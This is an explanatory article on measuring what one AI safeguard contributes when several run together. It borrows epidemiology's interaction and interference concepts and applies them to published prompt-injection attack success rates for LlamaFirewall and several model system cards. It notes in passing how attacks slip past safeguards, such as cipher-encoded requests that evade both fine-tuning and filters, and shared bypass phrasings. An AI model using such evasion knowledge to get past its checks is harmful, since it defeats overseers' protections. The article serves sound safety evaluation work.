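# Measuring the effect of one AI safeguard when several are deployed together

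## The causal question and what interference means

Developers of AI chat models use several safeguards at once, each a component meant to reduce harmful outputs such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The safeguards around a deployed model, in the order they run, form its stack. Measuring what one safeguard contributes is hard because its effect depends on which others are active, how attackers respond to it, and sometimes what happens to other users.

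A developer might already protect a model with safety fine-tuning, which is further training that makes the model more inclined to refuse dangerous requests, and a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's input. The developer then adds an output filter, a separate classifier that reads each answer before the user sees it and withholds the ones it scores as harmful. (Many deployments also have an input filter, which reads the request before the model does, and account enforcement, which suspends users who keep making harmful requests.) Harmful outputs fall, and someone asks how much of the drop the filter caused.

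The fall alone is not enough to answer that question. Attackers may have lost interest that month, or the developer may have reworded the system prompt in the same release. Even a measurement that ruled out such explanations would only show the filter's effect with this fine-tuning and system prompt in place, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in another deployment. Statisticians and epidemiologists have studied the same problem for decades, in drugs that alter each other's effects and patients who infect one another, and most of the concepts an evaluator needs come from their work.

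### Potential outcomes

A unit is the thing that receives a treatment and has an outcome. For a filter, it could be a prompt, a conversation, a user or an account. The choice matters because a filter acts on single answers, while a determined attacker works across many conversations. For now, the units are harmful prompts. The variables f, p and g represent the fine-tuning, the system prompt and the filter, and each is 1 when its safeguard is on and 0 when it is off. A configuration specifies whether each safeguard is on or off, so three safeguards have eight possible configurations.

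Yᵢ(f, p, g) is then 1 if prompt i would end in a harmful output under that configuration, and 0 if it would not. It is a potential outcome: what would happen to the unit under a stated configuration, whether or not anyone ever ran it. Each prompt has eight. The effect of the filter on prompt i, with the other two safeguards on, is

Yᵢ(1, 1, 1) − Yᵢ(1, 1, 0).

A value of −1 means that the filter stops a breach that would otherwise have happened. A value of 0 means that the filter doesn't change the outcome. This can happen because the model would have refused anyway, or because the prompt gets past every safeguard, including the filter.

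Averaging over all prompts gives the average treatment effect, E[Y(f, p, 1) − Y(f, p, 0)]. The filter has four such effects, one for each setting of f and p. Each is an estimand, the quantity one wants to know. The usual estimator, the calculation that approximates it from data, is the difference in means, which is the breach rate among units with the filter on minus the breach rate among units with it off. The breach rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful output. If chance alone decides which units get the filter, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference in means is a fair estimate.

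Random assignment is needed on live traffic because each conversation happens only once, under one configuration. In a laboratory, a tester can send the same prompt through all eight configurations, which comes close to showing every potential outcome. But models answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails on one run may succeed on the next. Testing with prompts written in advance also leaves out how people react to being blocked.

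Some invented breach rates, with the system prompt on throughout, show why the setting of the other safeguards cannot be left out:

| | Filter off | Filter on | Change due to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning off | 40% | 12% | −28 points |
| Fine-tuning on | 10% | 6% | −4 points |

Both entries in the last column are correct average treatment effects of the same filter.

### What the notation takes for granted

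Writing Yᵢ(f, p, g) as a single number relies on the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption (SUTVA), which the statistician Donald Rubin named in 1980. *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) defines it as the assumption that each individual has only one potential outcome under each exposure condition. SUTVA requires that no unit's outcome depend on the treatments of other units, and that each treatment come in only one version, or in versions that all have the same effect. According to *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011), Rubin credited the first condition to David Cox's work of 1958 and the second to Jerzy Neyman's of 1935.

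*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) reports Cox's definition that there is no interference between units if the observation on one unit is unaffected by the particular assignment of treatment to the others. Vaccines are the standard counterexample, because vaccinating one person can protect a neighbour whom that person would otherwise have infected. Interference could also occur among users of a chat model if an attacker whose account has the filter finds a phrasing that defeats it and posts the phrasing on a forum, where people with other accounts pick it up.

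When units interfere, the difference in means can have the wrong sign. VanderWeele and colleagues describe Michael Sobel's 2006 analysis of Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered relocation assistance, including housing vouchers, to randomly chosen residents of poor neighbourhoods. Families who stayed behind could lose social support when their neighbours left. Sobel showed that the difference in means estimates the effect of the voucher on those who received it minus the effect of others leaving on those who did not. This difference could be positive even if both effects were harmful, because the harm to those without vouchers could be larger.

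Something similar could happen if a developer put a filter on half of its accounts. Suppose every thousand accounts produced 100 harmful outputs a week before the trial. Once the filter is on, some attackers move to accounts without it, and the weekly rate becomes 60 per thousand in the filtered half and 140 in the unfiltered half. The difference in means suggests that the filter prevents 80 harmful outputs per thousand accounts, but the total has not changed. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran later defined separate direct, indirect, total and overall effects for such situations.

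### Interference between units, interaction between treatments

Engineers also use "interfere" in a looser sense, saying that two safeguards interfere when one changes what the other achieves. Some published research uses the word this way too. *Disease Interventions Can Interfere with One Another through Disease-Behaviour Interactions* describes a model in which the option of practising non-pharmaceutical interventions reduces how many people get vaccinated, with the difference in uptake usually between 5% and 15%. Here, interference between units means that one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, and interaction between treatments means that the effect of one treatment on a unit depends on which other treatments that unit receives.

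Interaction has a simple formula. For two treatments, let p₁₁ be the probability of the outcome with both present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities with only one present, and p₀₀ the probability with neither. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, measure interaction on the additive scale as

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀,

which is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. For the fine-tuning and the filter in the table this gives 6 − 10 − 12 + 40 = +24 points. The sign needs care. Epidemiologists mostly study exposures that cause harm, and for them a positive value means that the combination is worse than the sum of its parts. Safeguards lower the risk, so a positive value means overlap: together they remove 34 points, where the separate effects add up to 58.

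Whether two safeguards interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from lung cancer data, in which the risk was 0.0011 for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only and 0.0450 with both. On the additive scale, the interaction is positive, at 0.0299. On the multiplicative scale, the joint risk ratio divided by the product of the separate ones is 0.78, which is below the neutral value of 1, so the interaction is negative. They also cite a general result that if both exposures affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. So if we know only that two safeguards interact, and not on which scale, we know little more than that both have an effect.

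VanderWeele and Knol recommend using the additive scale to decide where to spend effort, because differences on that scale give the number of cases affected. In their example, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but a hundred doses cure three extra people there and five in the second group. Similarly, adding the filter prevents 280 harmful outputs per thousand harmful attempts on a model without fine-tuning, and 40 on a model with it.

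Some interactions remain under any change of scale. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction qualitative when the effect reverses direction. In their example, one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). They note that such reversals are relatively rare. A safeguard that lowered the breach rate in one stack and raised it in another would show this kind of interaction, and an evaluator would want to know about it whatever the scale.

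### When interaction turns into a SUTVA problem

Interaction between safeguards does not by itself violate SUTVA. If the treatment is the whole configuration, there are eight treatments, and each prompt has one potential outcome under each. SUTVA does not restrict how those eight outcomes relate to one another, so the filter's effect can be 28 points in one row of the table and 4 in the other.

Coding the treatment as "filter on" or "filter off" causes a problem when the other safeguards vary unrecorded. Suppose the developer runs two releases of the model, only one of them with safety fine-tuning, and the servers send each conversation to whichever release is free. The logs record only the filter's status. "Filter on" then covers two treatments, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the same conversation could end differently depending on which it received. "Filter off" also covers two treatments.

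Schwartz and colleagues explain hidden versions with a trial of cycling for weight loss. Everyone in the treatment group rides 30 miles a week on a local path, but the researchers do not know which rides are hilly and which are flat. Some people lose weight only on the hills, because climbing is hard work, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. The effect of "cycling" in this trial depends on how the rides were divided between hills and flat, and on how many participants respond differently to the two. If most of the rides were hilly, a health agency's programme on flat paths would not reproduce the result.

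The filter's measured effect depends on the share of conversations that reach the fine-tuned release, even if the filter and the experiment stay the same. If nine in ten do, the effect is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 28 = 6.4 points. If half do, it is 16 points.

Neither figure is an error. If the filter was randomly assigned, 6.4 points is a true causal effect, averaged over the mixture of versions that happened to be running. But it lacks transportability, meaning that we can't apply it to a stack with a different mixture. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of exchangeability, where the groups being compared differ in some other respect that affects the outcome. If the developer had switched on the filter for the fine-tuned release but not for the older one, the comparison would be 6% against 40%. That 34-point difference is larger than the filter's effect in either row, and most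 of it comes from the fine-tuning.

The obvious fix is to record each version and treat it as a separate treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss this for surgery, where the versions are the surgeons, and note that the data may not show who operated or may include too few patients per surgeon. The average is also sometimes more useful. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know how patients fare under surgery in general. Similarly, a developer who puts one filter in front of a dozen models could reasonably want the average over all twelve, provided everyone knows the number is an average.

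VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the difference between two versions of a treatment can matter for one outcome but not for another. For example, two builds of the filter that withhold exactly the same answers at different speeds count as one treatment when the outcome is the breach rate, but as two when it is the waiting time.

### A mapping between the two ideas

Interaction and interference are distinct, but the mathematics of interaction can also be used to study interference. Tyler VanderWeele, Jan Vandenbroucke, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and James Robins explained the connection in 2012 and applied it to vaccine trials. They write that the theory of causal interaction provides a conceptual framework for interference, and that randomisation makes it possible to test for specific forms of interference.

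The simplest setting is a trial that randomly assigns each of two housemates to vaccine or no vaccine. One of them, Anna, has infection outcome Y(a, b), where a is her own vaccination status and b is her housemate's, with 1 for unvaccinated and 0 for vaccinated. Formally, this is the same as one person receiving two treatments, with Anna's own vaccine as one and her housemate's as the other.

If there is no interference, b makes no difference to Anna, so p₁₁ equals p₁₀, p₀₁ equals p₀₀, and the interaction formula gives zero. A value further from zero than chance would produce is therefore evidence of interference. But a value of zero does not rule interference out, because a housemate's vaccine might cut Anna's risk by the same number of percentage points whether or not she has had her own. That would be interference without additive interaction, and comparing p₁₁ with p₁₀ would detect it.

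A stricter test can show that some people would catch the disease if neither they nor their housemate were vaccinated, but would escape it if either one alone were. For any one person, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) can be positive only if they fit this description, because each term is 0 or 1. So if the average across the trial is positive, such people must exist. Suppose infection rates are 30% when neither person is vaccinated, 12% when only the housemate is, and 10% when only the participant is. Then 30 − 12 − 10 = 8, so a housemate's vaccine alone would have protected at least 8% of participants.

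The same calculation would work for one filter on two linked accounts instead of two safeguards on one account. The practical difficulty is knowing which accounts are linked. A vaccine trial has a list of households, but a developer usually has a poor idea of which users talk to each other or are the same person, even though it can log every safeguard it switches on or off.

### Interaction and effect modification

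A further distinction matters as soon as the data come from real deployments. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, reserves "interaction" for the combined effect of two interventions. Effect modification means that the effect of one intervention differs across groups defined by a second variable, which nobody need have intervened on. In the notation above, there is interaction between system prompt and filter if

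E[Y(p=1, g=1) − Y(p=1, g=0)] differs from E[Y(p=0, g=1) − Y(p=0, g=0)],

where the evaluator sets p. There is effect modification if E[Y(g=1) − Y(g=0)] differs between the units that happen to have a system prompt and the units that happen not to.

VanderWeele illustrates the difference between effect modification and interaction with a randomised trial of a blood-pressure drug whose effect depends on a gene that also influences hair colour. The drug will appear to work better in people with one hair colour than in people with another, so hair colour modifies its effect. But dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works, so the drug and hair colour do not interact. Interaction can also occur without effect modification. A diet drug and exercise might reinforce each other, but if children who exercise a lot also eat more sugar, the sugar could offset this and make the drug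 appear equally effective in active and inactive children. VanderWeele considers exact cancellation unlikely in practice, though partial cancellation could still hide much of an interaction.

Suppose the developer randomly assigns the filter across business customers, some of whom have written their own strict system prompt. The filter lowers the breach rate by 2 points for customers with a strict prompt and by 9 points for the rest. A strict prompt may make the filter nearly redundant, but the gap could also arise because the customers who write strict prompts are banks, whose users seldom attempt sophisticated attacks. Randomising the filter makes both figures valid estimates of its effect within each group, but it doesn't justify a forecast of what the filter would do if the developer imposed strict prompts on everybody. For that, the developer would have to randomise the prompts too.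 Interaction and effect modification would then coincide, because customers with and without the strict prompt would no longer differ systematically in anything else.

Berrington de González and Cox use the term "intrinsic factors" for variables that nobody can assign, such as a person's sex. In their example, high coffee consumption was associated with a much lower risk of Parkinson's disease in men (relative risk 0.34) but with no evident reduction in women (1.09), so they consider a single average for both sexes meaningless. The language of a request can be treated in the same way. If a filter works well in English and hardly at all in Zulu, the evaluator should report the two results separately and need not ask what would happen if the developer "set" the language.

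### How the filter's measured effect can mislead

The developer who saw harmful outputs fall may have been relying on the wrong comparison. A vendor that tested the filter on a model without fine-tuning would truthfully advertise a 28-point reduction, but the developer's model already has fine-tuning, so the filter would reduce harmful outputs by only 4 points. The reduction is even smaller when the safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. For example, a request in an obscure cipher may get past the fine-tuning and the filter for the same reason, in which case the filter is weakest on the requests that fine-tuning fails to stop.

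Safeguards also change behaviour upstream and downstream. For example, a system prompt that asks for cautious wording could lead the model to give dangerous advice in a mild tone, which an unchanged filter then scores as harmless. An adaptive attacker, one who switches method in response to the safeguards in place, sends different prompts to a filtered model than to an unfiltered one, so a fixed list of test prompts measures the filter only against attackers who don't adapt.

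Y also leaves out some outcomes. A filter that withheld every answer would have a breach rate of zero, and the problem would appear only in the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that get no answer. Spillover is harder to see because it may occur outside the data. An attacker whom the filter stops can take the same request to another company's model, and the developer's logs will still record the block as a success.

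## Four effects one safeguard can have, and which of them published figures report

The filter in the earlier example had four effects, one for each on/off combination of the fine-tuning and the system prompt. In a stack of ten safeguards, each would have 512 effects. Nobody reports 512 numbers, so evaluators pick one or average several, and that choice can easily change the reported effect by a factor of five.

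Let b(S) be the breach rate when the safeguards in the set S are on and all others are off. Then b(∅) is the rate for the unprotected model, and b(N) is the rate for the full stack N of k safeguards. Effects below are measured as falls in the breach rate, so a positive number means the safeguard helps.

The stand-alone effect of safeguard i is the fall when it joins an unprotected model:

b(∅) − b({i}).

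This is the number for someone choosing a first safeguard for a model that has none.

The leave-one-out effect compares the full stack with the same stack minus i:

b(N∖{i}) − b(N).

A developer who wants to remove a filter to save the cost of running it needs this figure. A developer who plans to add a filter to an existing stack needs it too, because the gain from adding the filter last equals the loss from removing it again.

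The factorial main effect is the plain average over all settings of the other safeguards:

(1/2ᵏ⁻¹) × Σ [b(S) − b(S∪{i})], summed over every set S that does not contain i.

It is useful for comparing two filters that will go into many different deployments, when the evaluator doesn't know which other safeguards the buyers run and has no reason to think one combination is more likely than another.

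The Shapley share averages over orders instead of settings. Imagine switching the safeguards on one at a time, and note how far the breach rate falls when i's turn comes. The average of that fall over all k! possible orders is

Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [b(S) − b(S∪{i})],

where |S| is the number of safeguards already on. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. Its use here is dividing credit, for instance when a company wants to split a safety budget among the teams that built the safeguards.

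### Eight configurations

Another invented example shows how much the four effects can differ. The unprotected model has a breach rate of 0.40. Fine-tuning lets through 0.25 of the breaches that would otherwise happen, the filter lets through 0.20, and the system prompt lets through 0.80. Each fraction stays the same whichever other safeguards are on. Real safeguards often miss the same attempts, which this example ignores. The full stack has a breach rate of 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.016.

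| Other safeguards on | Filter off | Filter on | Fall | Fraction let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.20 |
| Prompt | 0.320 | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.20 |

The filter's stand-alone effect is the fall in the top row, 0.320, and its leave-one-out effect is the fall in the bottom row, 0.064. Its main effect, 0.180, is the average of the falls in all four rows, each weighted one quarter.

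The Shapley share averages the filter's effect over the six orders in which the three safeguards can be added. The filter comes first in two orders, with a fall of 0.320 each time, and last in two, with a fall of 0.064 each time. It comes second once after the prompt, with a fall of 0.256, and once after the fine-tuning, with a fall of 0.080. The six falls add up to 1.104, so their average is 0.184. The top and bottom rows therefore each get a weight of one third, and the middle rows one sixth each.

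The same calculations for all three safeguards give:

| | Stand-alone | Leave-one-out | Main effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.048 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| Filter | 0.320 | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.184 |
| Prompt | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Sum | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.372 | 0.384 |

The three safeguards together lower the breach rate by 0.400 − 0.016 = 0.384. Only the Shapley shares add up to that total, because the successive falls in any one order sum to 0.384 and averaging over orders preserves the sum. The main effects come close here, but the two averages can differ more when there are more safeguards. In a stack of ten, the main effect gives a weight of 1/512 to the safeguard's effect on the unprotected model, while the Shapley share gives it 1/10. With only two safeguards, the main effect and the Shapley share are identical, and both equal the midpoint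 between the stand-alone and leave-one-out effects.

The leave-one-out column is a poor guide to the effect of removing more than one safeguard. Removing both fine-tuning and the filter would raise the breach rate from 0.016 to 0.320, an increase of 0.304, but their leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.048 + 0.064 = 0.112. In the extreme case of two identical copies of a filter, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other catches everything it would have caught. A developer who deleted both copies because of those zeros would lose the filter altogether.

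Some papers report results for only one order of adding safeguards. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) concerns attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Without defences, 73.2% of attacks succeeded. Content filtering reduced this to 41.0%, adding structured prompts that mark the boundaries between instructions and data reduced it to 23.4%, and the complete framework reduced it to 8.7%. These steps of 32.2, 17.6 and 14.7 points add up to the total fall of 64.5 points. The 32.2 points are the stand-alone effect of content filtering, and the 14.7 points are the leave-one-out effect of the last part added, but the 17.6 points for the prompts are neither kind of effect. In the invented example, the filter's effect when added second is 0.080 if fine-tuning came first and 0.256 if the prompt did, so a ranking of components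 based on one order may mostly reflect which was added first.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

The sum of 0.700 can exceed the total of 0.384 without any error, and the same thing happens with attributable fractions in epidemiology. The attributable fraction of an exposure is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. In the lung cancer data from VanderWeele and Knol, the attributable fractions among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos are 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos, which sum to 164%.

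Each fraction counts a cancer only once. A cancer that needs both exposures belongs in both fractions, because it would not have happened if either exposure had been absent. The case of safeguards is closely parallel, because removing a hazard from someone exposed to two is like adding a safeguard to an unprotected model. In the example, the filter alone would stop 80% of the breaches, fine-tuning alone 75% and the prompt alone 20%. Any of several safeguards would have stopped many of these attempts, so the total of 175% counts those attempts two or three times.

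The excess over 100% depends on how the risks combine. Berrington de González and Cox give relative risks from a different study of the same two exposures, compared with people exposed to neither: 10.2 for asbestos only, 21.7 for smoking only and 43.1 for both. With these figures, the fractions are about 76% for smoking and 50% for asbestos, or 126% together. If the two risks had added, the relative risk for both would have been 30.9 and the fractions would have totalled 97%. The difference between 43.1 and 30.9 was not statistically significant, so the excess in that study could be due to chance.

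VanderWeele (2016), in *Explanation in causal inference*, describes a case where the overlap is useful. Certain genetic variants raise the risk of lung cancer, and nobody can remove them from a patient, but eliminating smoking would eliminate almost all of their effect. Similarly, a developer who can't retrain a model might ask which filter would most reduce the effect of a weakness in its training. VanderWeele more broadly advises settling the policy question before choosing a measure, since different measures correspond to different questions.

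### The scale decides whether these safeguards interact

In the eight-configuration example, the filter's effect ranges from 0.064 to 0.320, so the safeguards interact on the difference scale. For the filter and fine-tuning without the prompt, the interaction formula gives 0.020 − 0.100 − 0.080 + 0.400 = +0.240. But the filter lets through exactly one fifth of the breaches in every row, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale.

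Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Here, taking logarithms makes them additive. Turning on the filter lowers the natural logarithm of the breach rate by 1.61 in all four rows, so the stand-alone effect, leave-one-out effect, main effect and Shapley share all equal 1.61. The four measures disagreed earlier only because they were calculated from the breach rate itself.

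Additivity alone doesn't make the logarithm the right scale. Berrington de González and Cox warn against achieving additivity by using a scale that people find hard to interpret, and a fall of 1.61 in the logarithm means little to anyone deciding whether to pay for a filter. The difference in breach rates is still best for that decision because it measures how many harmful outputs the filter prevents. The ratio is better for carrying a result from one stack to another. If the filter lets through a fifth of the harmful outputs that reach it in every stack, an evaluator can predict a new stack's breach rate with the filter added by multiplying its current rate by 0.20.

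The same safeguards that do not interact when effects are measured as ratios of breach rates do interact when ratios of safe rates are used. Adding the filter to the unprotected model raises the share of attempts that end safely from 0.600 to 0.920, a ratio of 1.53. Adding it last to the stack raises that share from 0.920 to 0.984, a ratio of 1.07.

A safeguard's Shapley share also depends on whether the total fall is measured in the breach rate or in its logarithm. The filter's share is 48% using the rate and exactly 50% using the logarithm, while the prompt's share drops from 9% to 7%.

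### The case against Shapley shares

Shapley shares average over many configurations, including some that nobody would deploy. No major developer would release a chat model without safety fine-tuning, yet configurations without fine-tuning carry half of the weight in the filter's share. They supply 0.149 of its 0.184, because the filter has the largest effect when few other safeguards are on. A manager who used 0.184 to forecast the filter's effect for the company's users would overestimate it by a factor of almost three, since its effect in the full stack is 0.064.

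The usual defence is that a share of credit is not meant as a forecast. The total of 0.384 already takes the unprotected model as its starting point, and anyone dividing that total must account for the steps between that model and the fully protected one. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; members who contribute the same in every combination get equal shares; a member who never changes anything gets nothing; and the shares for two games played together equal the sum of the shares for each. The last condition lets an evaluator calculate shares separately for cyber attacks and for weapons questions, weight each by its proportion of the attempts, and add them.

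I would add nothing to that if the starting point were obvious, but it isn't.

 

A developer who would never ship a model without fine-tuning can take the fine-tuned model as the baseline and divide only the fall from 0.100 to 0.016. The filter's share is then 0.072 and the prompt's is 0.012, which add up to 0.084. The developer might plausibly run every configuration in this calculation. But the change of baseline has reduced the filter's share from 0.184 to 0.072, and the mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use.

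The shares also depend on what counts as one safeguard. Without the prompt, fine-tuning and the filter get shares of 0.180 and 0.200. Suppose two teams each did one round of the fine-tuning, with each round halving the breach rate, and each team wants its round counted separately. Counting them separately does not change the breach rates with both rounds on, but it lowers the filter's share to 0.187. Anyone who ties money to Shapley shares should settle the list of safeguards first, or teams will have a reason to split their work into more pieces.

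### LlamaFirewall's two guards

Meta's LlamaFirewall is one of the few systems with enough published figures to calculate more than one effect. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three guards for AI agents. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that looks for attempts to override the model's instructions. AlignmentCheck is a language model that reads the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent's goal has changed. CodeShield checks generated code for security flaws.

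Meta tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated prompt injection attacks. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025), a news article on the release, gives an attack success rate of 17.6% without guards, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 alone, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% for the combination. Treating the combination as these two guards gives all four configurations, and so the following effects in percentage points:

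| | Stand-alone | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 17.6 − 7.5 = 10.1 | 2.9 − 1.75 = 1.15 |
| AlignmentCheck | 17.6 − 2.9 = 14.7 | 7.5 − 1.75 = 5.75 |
| Sum | 24.8 | 6.9 |

The combination lowers the rate by 15.85 points, which headlines report as a "90% reduction". Shapley shares would assign about 5.6 of those points to PromptGuard 2 and 10.2 to AlignmentCheck. But for a team that already runs AlignmentCheck, the relevant number for PromptGuard 2 is 1.15 points, about a ninth of its stand-alone effect.

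These guards interact on the ratio scale as well. PromptGuard 2 stops 57% of otherwise successful attacks when it works alone and 40% when AlignmentCheck is also on. If it had stopped 57% in both cases, the attack success rate with both on would have been about 1.2% instead of 1.75%. The higher rate is consistent with the guards tending to miss some of the same attacks.

The 1.15 points may not be due to PromptGuard 2 alone. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a guide to installing the system, attributes the 1.75% to all three guards, so CodeShield may have been on and stopped some of the attacks. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports a separate comparison of prompt classifiers on AgentDojo in which 3.3% of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard 2. The same guard can't have let through both 7.5% and 3.3% under identical conditions, so the threshold, the attacks or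 the agents must have differed. If the threshold differed, the two figures come from different versions of the treatment.

According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, the AgentDojo test covered agents built on ten different language models. Any safety training those models had was in effect throughout, including in the "without guards" condition. Each stand-alone effect is therefore the effect of adding one guard when LlamaFirewall's other guards are off but the model's safety training, if any, is still in place.

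Guards also have drawbacks, such as fewer legitimate tasks completed, and a single guard can have four different effects on each drawback. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* reports that 47.7% of legitimate tasks were completed without the guards and 42.7% with the combination. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* reports that PromptGuard 2 alone caused little loss, but a team adding it to AlignmentCheck would want to know how many more tasks are lost at that step, to compare with the 1.15-point benefit.

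*CT0* (2026), a paper on a transformer model for cybersecurity, shows that a guard's stand-alone attack figure can leave out a large loss of completed tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes. A guard called S1 cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another, S2, did better on both, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A fixed list of text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of 64 tasks while under attack, compared with 42 without the guard. These are all stand-alone effects because no guard ran alongside another. They would support choosing S2 as the only guard, but they don't measure what S1 would add to it.

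### With and without safeguards in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards give results with and without safeguards, and working out which effect each pair of results measures takes some care.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports prompt injection tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attack success rate for Opus 5 with extended thinking was 0.56% "without safeguards" and 0.18% with probes, classifiers that inspect the results of the agent's tool calls before the model acts on them. Because the baseline model already had all of its safety training, the difference of 0.38 percentage points is the effect of the probes with training on and other safeguards off, not their stand-alone effect. It would be a leave-one-out effect only for a product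 whose only safeguards were training and probes.

The results for other models in the same test are a good illustration of scale:

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Fall (points) | Fraction let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 13.33 | 0.24 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 2.09% | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
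| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.04 | 0.91 |

In the first four rows, the fall shrinks by a factor of 60, while the fraction let through stays between about a quarter and a third. An evaluator who had seen only the Opus 4.8 result could have predicted the Opus 5 result quite well from that fraction, but not at all from the fall. Mythos 5 doesn't fit this pattern, so the fraction isn't stable across all models.

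A safeguard's measured effect depends as much on the unit, attempts or scenarios, as on the scale. For Opus 4.8 without thinking, the probes let through 24% of the successful attempts, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 26, which is 68% of the original number. The safeguard is much weaker against an attacker who can try 200 times than the per-attempt rate suggests. VentureBeat reported a similar gap from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For Mythos 5 in the coding test, fewer attempts succeeded with probes, but the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

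For browser use, Anthropic tested "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both on, the attack success rate for Opus 5 with thinking fell from 3.70% to zero, and for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Neither safeguard's own contribution can be worked out from these combined figures. Anthropic notes that the probes are always on in Claude Cowork, the product in the test. A customer deciding whether to enable auto mode would therefore need to compare it with probes alone, but Anthropic left that configuration out in order to compare the raw model with its safest setup.

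The phrase "with safeguards" can also change meaning between cards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* took its figures from the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% in both that card and the later one, but the rate with safeguards was 0.5% in the May card and 0.08% in the later one. The most likely explanation is that the safeguards changed, since the rate without them was the same.

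A chart on Anthropic's page about prompt injection defences does this better. It shows results for four models without safeguards, with the Chrome extension's old safeguards, and with its improved ones. Readers can separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of having safeguards at all, and check whether either depends on the model. They can't see the effect of each individual safeguard, because the chart only shows the safeguards as a bundle.

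Two other comparisons isolate a single safeguard. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic gives results with and without the default system prompt of its chat product. On 300 harmful requests about elections, the model gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time without the prompt and 100% with it. This measures the prompt's effect on a model that has already been trained, which left at most a third of a point to gain. In longer conversations, the rate of appropriate responses was 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference well inside the margins of error.

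The same card comes closest to reporting a stand-alone effect of training. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced harmlessness training, and the fully trained versions on running deceptive influence campaigns on simulated social media, with extra safeguards off for both. The helpful-only variant scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, while the fully trained versions refused to take part. This is not quite the stand-alone effect, because the variant has some harmlessness training and the score measures how well a campaign went rather than how often an attempt ended in harm.

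Many published figures describe a single configuration, so they don't measure an effect, which is a difference between two configurations. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives one robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Comparisons between developers' models do give a difference, but it can't be credited to any one safeguard. On a prompt injection benchmark in the Opus 5 card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also differ in training data, size and many other ways, any of which could contribute to the gap of 18 percentage points. The benchmark includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as well, but Anthropic warns that its result is not directly comparable, because the competition that supplied the attacks had included that model.

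### Testing singly and in combination

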